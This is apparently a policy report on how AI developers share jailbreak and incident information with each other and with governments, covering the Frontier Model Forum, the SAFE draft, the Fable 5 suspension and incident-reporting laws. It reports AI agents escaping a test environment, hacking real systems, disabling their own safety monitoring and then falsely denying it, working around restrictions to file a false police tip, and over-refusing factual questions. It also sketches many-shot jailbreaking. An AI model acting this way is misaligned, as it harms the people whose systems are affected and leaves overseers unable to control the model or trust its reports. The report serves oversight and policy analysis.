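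The members had also used the exchange to develop resources for dual-use prompts, which could come from an honest user or an attacker. A question about how anthrax spreads might come from a nursing student or from someone planning to release it. The resources include guidance on how models should answer such questions and datasets for testing whether they follow it. The Forum planned to say more about them later in the year and to distribute some material privately because it was too sensitive to publish.

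In its May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It did not describe any of these improvements, though it could have done so without naming companies or revealing prompts. For example, it could have reported that a warning from one member had allowed two others to block a jailbreak.

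The Frontier Model Forum still described the exchange as a pilot among its own members. In February it had said it intended to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. As of June, its *FMF Information Sharing* page listed no new participants.

The companies outside the Forum matter because the same jailbreak can work on many companies' chatbots. One of the two jailbreaks that the CERT Coordination Center publicized in April 2025 worked on eight chatbots, five of them made by Forum members. If Anthropic had discovered that jailbreak and warned only the other members, the warning would not have reached the makers of DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's chatbot.

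Several basic facts about the exchange remain private:

- the text of the agreement;
- how many warnings members have sent, and how quickly;
- which companies sent them and which only received them;
- whether a member ever has to share anything;
- what happens to a member that withholds a serious flaw.

The Forum calls the sharing voluntary, and Meserole described the contract to Congress as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". Members therefore probably have no duty to report any particular flaw. The agreement could still contain rules for those who choose to share, such as a deadline for urgent warnings, but outsiders cannot check this. Details of how members implement and use the agreement "are unclear", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's work on grading AI companies.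 The Forum has since published the permitted uses, but not how often members have used the exchange.

One member could in principle receive everything and contribute nothing. The other five would presumably notice and might start to hold back too. Customers and officials wouldn't know, because the list of members would stay the same.

Longpre and Appel point out that outside researchers often report a flaw to only one developer. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the other members ever hear of it. Anthropic's bounty terms let the company share whatever participants submit, so it could pass a winning biology jailbreak to Google and OpenAI on the day it arrived, although the researcher who found it isn't allowed to. Anthropic hasn't said whether it shares submissions with other developers.

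### Stopping the copying of models

The best-known use of the exchange concerns a commercial threat called adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher" model. Companies legitimately do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, someone else collects the teacher's answers on an industrial scale, in breach of the terms of service, and uses them to build a competing product.

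Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies have begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. All three had published material about the problem that February, so they seem to have started cooperating within weeks of raising it in public. This speed can't fairly be compared with the 20 months before the agreement, because the legal work was already done by 2026.

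The three have good reason to cooperate here. Each loses customers if a rival can cheaply reproduce its model, and each can recognize the copying sooner if the others describe the accounts and patterns of questions they have seen. Sharing this information doesn't require anyone to admit an embarrassing failure, whereas a company that shares a jailbreak admits that its own safeguards didn't work and may help a competitor avoid the same bad publicity.

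But this doesn't show that the exchange works better against copying than against jailbreaks. The Forum says members have shared jailbreaks too, and it has published no figures for either. Bloomberg's sources said companies had started to work together, but didn't report that copying had fallen. Members also have a common interest in stopping the worst jailbreaks, because a terrorist attack planned with one company's chatbot would probably bring strict new rules for all of them. The episode makes it plausible that companies share most readily when they have money at stake and few failures of their own to admit.

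Whether copying belongs in the exchange is also debatable. It could count as a threat under the agreement if collecting answers through accounts that break the terms of service is "unauthorized access". But recipients are allowed to use the information only for safety and security, so the companies have to treat copying as more than a commercial problem.

Meserole made that case to Congress two months after Bloomberg's report. He argued that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so hostile governments could use the copies against the United States. If the copy's developer then releases it openly, criminals can use it too. This is a reasonable security argument. But the companies would want to stop the copying even if every copy were harmless, so the episode is weak evidence that they are keeping a promise about safety.

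Copying raises an especially awkward antitrust question because three companies are exchanging information about their own competitors. If they agreed to refuse service to the same customers, the excluded companies could call it a boycott. Meserole specifically asked for guidance on this subject.

### Direct contact between rivals

Developers sometimes warn each other without a formal agreement. In April 2024, nearly a year before the members signed their agreement, Anthropic published a technique called many-shot jailbreaking and said it had already briefed other developers about it. The attacker fills a very long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

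The Frontier Model Forum also helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published, and about OpenAI's reports on how criminals and hostile governments misuse its products. Lawyers can approve this kind of sharing relatively easily because the company plans to publish anyway. It is less useful for sharing flaws that a company would prefer to keep private.

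OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, which avoided mistakes but made them less useful.

A rival's testers can catch problems that a company's own staff no longer notice, and have no reason to go easy on its models. The two companies also showed that they could publicly criticize each other's models without revealing how to attack them. But this was a single exercise between two companies, not a regular exchange, and it tested models already on sale, so it could not prevent a flawed release.

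### The SAFE proposal

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of nearly 40 technology companies and organizations that build open security tools for AI. The members included Microsoft, Adobe and Cisco, but Muncaster (2026) noted in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent. The launch came days after news that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

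Eight days later, the alliance published a draft plan for sharing information about such incidents, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Hugging Face helped write it, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). By then the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon, which had just joined (NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*).

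SAFE is much more specific than anything the Forum has published. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system broke into someone else's computers, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as the prompts and a record of every action the AI took. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Under this rule, a company would have to report an incident even if its model had mistaken a real website for a simulated one.

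Under the draft, a member would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and four business days to send SAFE a confidential first report. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate. An update on repairs would follow within 90 days.

This timetable partly addresses the Forum's objection that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume a company has already found the cause. Under SAFE, a company could report on the fourth day that its agent had entered someone else's server, and explain the cause weeks later.

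| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Pilot, after members signed in March 2025 | Request for comments |
| Participants | Six AI developers | Developers, cloud providers, independent researchers and others |
| Subject | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Security incidents and near misses involving AI agents |
| Duty to share | None known | Yes, for members |
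| First deadline | None published | As soon as possible for affected organizations; four business days for SAFE |
| Public information | Occasional summaries | A preliminary report within 30 days, where appropriate |
| Legal protection | Yes, but terms not published | No formal safe harbor |

The lack of a safe harbor may be SAFE's biggest weakness. A company that promptly reported a break-in would create a dated record that the victim's lawyers could ask for. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But supporting a draft is easier than filing the first damaging report under it. The alliance relies on cybersecurity teams' long-standing habit of exchanging warnings, but those warnings have mostly been about attacks by outsiders, and companies may be less candid when their own product carries out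 the attack.

SAFE also wouldn't replace the Forum's exchange, because it covers incidents involving agents. A jailbreak found in a lab but never used would not clearly qualify. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments, so it did not yet bind any company.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three developers missing from the alliance's launch, hope to start their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Among other things, it would set standards for reporting safety incidents. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier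 AI*, found no account of the new body's enforcement powers. Without powers like FINRA's to fine members and expel them from the industry, it would be much more like the Forum than like FINRA.

### Confidential warnings and public totals

The SAFE draft is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA removes identifying details, then puts many of the reports in a public database and describes selected cases in a monthly newsletter. It also publishes how many reports it receives. Anyone can therefore see that the system is heavily used and what kinds of mistakes people report, without learning who made them.

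Aviation is an imperfect comparison. NASA doesn't compete with the airlines, whereas the Forum has only six members, all of them rivals. Pilots also have a personal reason to take part, because they can often avoid a penalty by reporting an unintentional violation. The Forum is probably most similar to the information sharing and analysis centers through which banks, power companies and other industries exchange warnings about cyberattacks. These centers also keep individual warnings confidential, though the one for banks publishes a yearly report on the threats its members face.

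The Frontier Model Forum has good reasons to keep the warnings themselves secret. Attackers could use a working jailbreak, and companies share less when sharing could get them fined or sued. Meserole wants the government to clarify when it might have to disclose information that companies share with it voluntarily, because uncertainty about this could also discourage sharing.

None of this is a strong argument against publishing totals. The Forum could report each year how many warnings members exchanged, how long a typical warning took to arrive, and how often the recipient found that its own model was affected. An attacker would learn nothing useful from these numbers, but insurers might. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies and finding out whether safeguards work among the uses of incident reports.

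Because the Forum has only six members, an unusual total might reveal which member was behind it. Members could also inflate the total by reporting 1,000 similar prompts as 1,000 vulnerabilities. Meserole told Congress that sharing channels should focus on meaningful signals, not volume, but a target for the number of reports would encourage volume. The time a warning takes to arrive would be a better measure, because if the Forum counts only serious warnings, a company can't improve its result by sending more trivial ones. The Forum could set the cutoff using the severity scale it has proposed for jailbreaks.

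An independent auditor could check the records without publishing them, which would ease the fear of exposing a member. The auditor might confirm that all six companies had contributed in the past year and that serious warnings had arrived within a week. Members would have to trust one more outsider with sensitive material, but they already let outside organizations test their unreleased models.

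Companies can also disclose failures without waiting for the Forum. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed six more incidents involving its own AI, along with a framework for reporting misalignment, or behavior that departs from what a model's developers intended (Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Competitors could read about the incidents at the same time as everyone else. A company willing to publish its own individual failures should find it easier to accept an anonymous annual total.

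## What do AI developers tell governments, and how soon?

Five AI developers let the US government test their models before release, which shows officials what the models can do. Officials learn about problems after release much less reliably. In June 2026, the White House heard about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 from Amazon rather than from the model's developer, Anthropic. The same month, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and the Australian government didn't find out until September.

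Neither case clearly breaks the information-sharing pledge, mostly because the pledge asks for so little.

### Testing agreements with the US government

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which announced them on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST said the tests would build on the voluntary commitments, so these agreements are the closest thing to an official channel for the pledge to share information with governments.

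The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. A company that withheld a model would annoy the government but probably wouldn't be taken to court.

Officials who want to know whether a model will help someone make a pathogen can test it themselves instead of relying on the developer's answer. But a test covers only the model and safeguards that the testers have at the time. If a customer finds a jailbreak two months later, or an agent enters someone's server without permission, officials will know only if someone tells them. NIST's announcement contains no promise to report such events.

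The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and kept the agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agency has renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Four of these five developers signed the 2023 White House commitments. The two NIST announcements don't mention the other twelve signatories, including Amazon and Meta.

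By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed all its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

NIST also says the agreements "support information-sharing", but doesn't explain what the companies share beyond the models. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 that could have filled this gap. It had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month, so people without a copy couldn't check whether developers had followed it.

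CAISI may also have become a less dependable recipient. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that a November 2026 Associated Press investigation found the government's AI testing body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House had recently asked the body's staff to report informally to a White House office. (PBS calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is apparently CAISI under a new name.) Companies may be more candid with technical staff at a standards agency than with political appointees, especially after what happened to Anthropic in June.

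### What the tests have found

Most of what the public knows about flaws found through these agreements comes from the companies. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of receiving the report. The company also said UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its biology safeguards. Anthropic published a similar account the same month, describing a universal jailbreak that led it to redesign part of its safeguards.

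This is good evidence that government testers find serious flaws and that companies repair them, quickly in at least one case. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and published them after the repairs, when the findings reflected well on everyone. They would have less reason to publicize a flaw they had disputed or left unrepaired.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI and also relies on companies to grant access voluntarily. In 2026, its access depended on the US government as well. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

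The pledge refers to "governments" collectively, but they did not all want the same thing. A developer that followed the American request would have told Britain less, and could have defended this by citing the phrase "as appropriate".

### Fable 5, from release to return

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. In the preceding weeks, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

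Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards within about two days of the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", though the account gives no date. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

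On the morning of Friday 12 June, senior officials met to decide what to do. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a White House official who said they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings. Over three calls, Bessent and others then urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model. Amodei argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify withdrawing it.

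At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Meanwhile, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more coding requests that are harmless. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

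### Who told whom?

Amazon most likely told Anthropic first, then the White House, which then told Anthropic that it was worried. The first step is the least certain. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* also says that Amazon went to Anthropic first, but attributes this only to unspecified reports. In its statement on the evening of the order, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it "believe[d]" was the basis of the government's decision, so apparently nobody in the government had confirmed this.

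It is also unclear why Amazon told the government. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy raised the subject himself during an unrelated call. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was answering a request for feedback from the administration. Both could be true if officials had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model and Jassy used the call to give it. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

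At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which doesn't name them or say what they reported. If some were Anthropic's competitors, they had an obvious interest in the outcome. Amazon had the opposite interest, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

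The government and Anthropic disagree about nearly everything else. Much of the table below comes from anonymous sources who are defending one side. The table also draws on *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

| Disputed point | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government accept the release? | Anthropic failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity | Anthropic gave notice several times, and the government explicitly approved |
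| When did the two sides talk on 12 June? | For hours, starting early on Friday | Officials first asked for Amodei around noon, and at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, Amodei would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model | No, it did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| How serious was the flaw? | It unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | It was minor, and weaker models could do the same things |
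| Had a group linked to China gained access? | The government suspected so | The White House never raised this with the company |

The last row comes from Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. The government never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

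Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the flaw was. It tested several other models, including some from competitors and some much weaker ones of its own, and reports that they could match what Fable 5 had done. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty expert, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that other officials had just judged inadequate. But the only public account of CAISI's opinion is Anthropic's, and officials may have known things they couldn't publish.

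### Should Anthropic have made the call itself?

None of these accounts describes Anthropic telling the government about Amazon's finding before the government raised it. That would be unremarkable if the finding was as minor as Anthropic believed. People regularly find narrow jailbreaks of every popular model, and reporting each one would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

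Fable 5 was an unusual model, though, because Anthropic had described the unrestricted version as too dangerous for general release. According to Axios, the administration had also threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over who could use Mythos. Anthropic could easily have sent CAISI a short message on the day Amazon's report arrived, explaining what the researchers had found and why weaker models could do it too. Officials would have heard Anthropic's assessment before Jassy's alarm. That might not have changed their minds, but they would have had less reason to think the company was hiding something or wasn't taking them seriously.

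The standing channels seem to have been little used. CAISI is supposed to be the industry's main government contact for testing, but the warning went to the White House and the Treasury. Cai and Haslett name eight officials who joined the meeting or the calls on 12 June, and none came from CAISI. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has an exchange for such warnings, but the accounts don't mention the Forum.

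It also mattered who found the flaw. Amazon's chief executive was already on the phone to the White House, whereas an independent researcher who found a worse flaw through Anthropic's biology bounty would be bound by an NDA with no published exception for disclosure to officials.

People disagree about what other developers will learn from the episode. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, according to Nolan. This is plausible, because a company that volunteers a flaw can't know whether the government will welcome the report or respond with a 90-minute ultimatum. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it. If other companies believe that, they have reason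 to report their flaws early, before somebody else does. The government could encourage this by saying in advance how it will treat a company that comes forward. Anthropic and its partners drafted their severity scale for jailbreaks partly so that companies and officials could discuss the danger in the same terms.

### What Anthropic promised afterwards

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made the US government a set of promises that go well beyond the 2023 pledge. Outlining them, Fortune (2026) presented them as a way to settle security concerns early and avoid another delayed release. Anthropic said it would:

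- give designated agencies earlier access to models that push forward capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help with the tests;
- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the "appropriate government counterparts";
- share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently;
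- send officials its reports on how criminals and hostile states misuse its models before it publishes them;
- take part in the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws;
- set aside computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

Only the second promise would have applied to Amazon's finding. It has a trigger, a recipient and a speed, all of which the 2023 pledge lacks, but each is vague. Anthropic decides what is "significant", and in June it thought the bypass was not. "Quickly" could mean an hour or a month. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one somebody is using to attack a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying defenses immediately after confirming the severity. It set no similar standard for telling the government.

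The promise also covers only what people do to the model, such as jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, which involve a user trying to get around the rules. Within weeks, Claude was involved in a problem where no user was trying to do that.

### Late detection and late notice

A government can hear about an incident late because the company didn't notice it, or because the company noticed and waited to report it. A company that misses incidents needs to monitor its agents better, while one that delays reporting them needs a deadline.

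In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

These dates show a delay of about three months, but they don't show who was at fault. If OpenAI saw the breach in its records in June, it waited months to tell a government that somebody had got into a health system. If it found the breach in September while reviewing old records, it may have told Australia within days, and the failure was that nobody had been watching the agent. That would also be worrying, because if OpenAI missed this breach for three months, it may have missed others.

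OpenAI's later disclosures make it seem plausible that the company reviewed old records. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026). A company that reports each incident as it happens would not usually have so many from the same two months. But the dates would also fit if OpenAI had known about most of the cases since early summer and decided in the fall to publish them together.

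Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this could be a "benign" excess of persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases are relevant to late detection because a company may have no record to review if an agent can switch off the system that monitors it.

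In a smaller incident in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both 2026) cover the case. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

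That complaint doesn't distinguish between the two failures, either of which may have caused most of the delay. Anthropic included the false tip in a wider account on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, without the company intending it to. In most cases it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a sensible response to late detection, since an agent without internet access can't file a police tip.

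These incidents happened during the company's own tests and internal work, where a developer has its best chance of noticing that an agent has misbehaved. When a customer is running the agent, the developer may have limited access to the records, for good privacy reasons.

Both companies mainly explained why the agents misbehaved, and said less about why the people affected had to wait to be told. A published list of incidents would be much more useful if each entry gave the dates on which the incident happened, the company noticed it, and the company told the people affected. Readers could then see how much of the delay came before the company noticed the incident and how much came after. These dates are not sensitive, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a company took nine weeks to read its logs.

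Reporting rules usually start the clock when a company discovers an incident, so a company can avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents. Starting the clock when the incident happens would be harsh on a company that had monitored its agents carefully and still missed something. A better rule would combine a short deadline after discovery with a duty to check, at least every few days, the records of any agent that can reach the open internet.

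### Does any of this break the pledge?

The signatories promised only to "work toward" sharing information with governments and to "engage closely" with them "as appropriate". Anthropic's conduct over Fable 5 easily meets that standard. It let two governments attack the model's safeguards before release and, by its own account, told the US government the release date in advance. Even if Anthropic should have passed on Amazon's report, one such failure doesn't show that it stopped working toward sharing information. OpenAI's agreements with CAISI are likewise evidence that it kept the pledge.

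The Medicare breach is harder to excuse. "As appropriate" leaves the decision to the company, but it is hard to think of a stronger case for telling a government than when the company's own agent has broken into that government's system. If OpenAI knew in June and waited until September, it acted against the purpose of the pledge on any fair reading. It could still argue that it kept to the literal wording, since the text doesn't mention incidents and OpenAI did eventually tell Australia. It could also argue that, because it made the promise at the White House, the pledge covered only the United States and whichever other governments it chose to work with. That argument is weak because the text uses the plural without any such limit.

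The false police tip raises the question of whether a city police department counts as a "government". The drafters in 2023 were probably thinking of national officials worried about weapons and cyberattacks, not local detectives handling tips about cold cases. But as companies deploy more agents on the internet, the public body that most needs a warning will often be a local one whose staff have never heard of CAISI.

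A company would clearly break the pledge only if it refused to deal with governments at all or deliberately hid a serious danger from them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic did either. Some newer laws do name a recipient and set a deadline in days or hours. European officials have been asking both companies how they contain their agents.

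## Have laws replaced the pledges?

Laws have mostly not replaced the pledges. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to report certain serious incidents to officials, which covers part of the information-sharing pledge. But no law in these places requires developers to warn each other about flaws or reward outsiders for finding them. The strongest protection for researchers comes from a voluntary European code.

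The companies said in 2023 that they intended to keep their commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, so a company that wanted to close its bounty could argue that a law had replaced its commitment.

### What companies must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the act copies most of California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline.

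The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that the Code is voluntary and that companies can show they comply with the Act in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code that summer, while Meta refused.

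| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Events | "Critical safety incidents" | Same definition | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks, deaths and serious harm to health, property or rights |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
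| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Public information about incidents | Anonymized yearly summary from January 2027 | Anonymized yearly summary from January 2028 | None required by the Code |

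In both states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The states' definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
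- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The laws define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

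Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm. It might have covered the OpenAI agent that weakened the company's monitoring and then denied doing so, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had risen.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital supplier's computers and causes $10 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. A company that has signed the European Code has five days to report the cyberattack if it counts as a serious breach. California and New York law would probably not require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

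The state laws also apply only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Several of the 16 signatories probably do not train models that large, and a developer that built an equally capable model with less computation could fall outside the laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the state's definition of which companies are covered.

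The Code deals better with two problems from earlier cases. First, a company can delay its deadline by not looking for incidents. Companies that sign the Code agree to check police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases, and their deadline starts once they consider it reasonably likely that their model was involved. Second, the Frontier Model Forum complained that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. Under the Code, the first report covers the basic facts, including when the incident started and ended. The root cause analysis can follow in updates at least every four weeks, or in a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

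Developers must also tell officials about dangers that haven't yet caused harm. In California and New York, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Under the Code, companies give the AI Office a detailed report on each new model by the time it goes on sale. They must update the report if something seriously undermines their case that the model is safe. A universal biology jailbreak could do that, so the Code may require a company to tell the AI Office about one even if nobody has misused it. But the company only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time", which could be weeks after the discovery.

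### Must developers warn each other?

None of the three laws requires a developer to warn a competitor. The Code comes closest, with an introductory passage in which companies recognize that cooperation "may involve" agreements to share information about risks. This is about as weak as the wording of the 2023 pledge, under which a forum "can facilitate" sharing.

The Code does not require companies to send such warnings, even though it creates a need for them. One reason for a company to update its safety report is a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", which could be a competitor's. If Google's model helped someone attack a power station, OpenAI might have to reconsider whether its own model was safe, but the Code would not require Google to tell OpenAI what had happened.

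Officials could pass the warning on, but the state laws don't require them to. California may send incident reports to the federal government and other public bodies, and New York may send them to other government entities. The RAISE Act also lets New York's new office consider additional reporting rules, including ones on "sharing plans and protocols", but it doesn't specify who would share with whom.

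### Channels for outside reports

When a developer covered by the state laws releases a new frontier model, it must publish a way for people to contact it. An ordinary email address seems to be enough, and the developer doesn't have to reply. Both states must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Officials must review reports from companies, but they can choose whether to review those from the public. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone, it doesn't count as a critical safety incident.

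The Code mentions bug bounties twice. Bounties for model flaws are one of 11 examples it gives of how a company might monitor a model after release, alongside user feedback and anonymous reporting channels. A company could choose other methods and offer no bounties.

The Code is firmer on security flaws. It lists competitive bug bounties for public-facing systems among the measures a company should adopt "as appropriate", and a company that departs from the list must achieve the same objective another way. The Code also lists a secure channel for outsiders to report security issues. It therefore gives priority to security flaws, as the companies' own bounties do.

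### The Code's protection for evaluators

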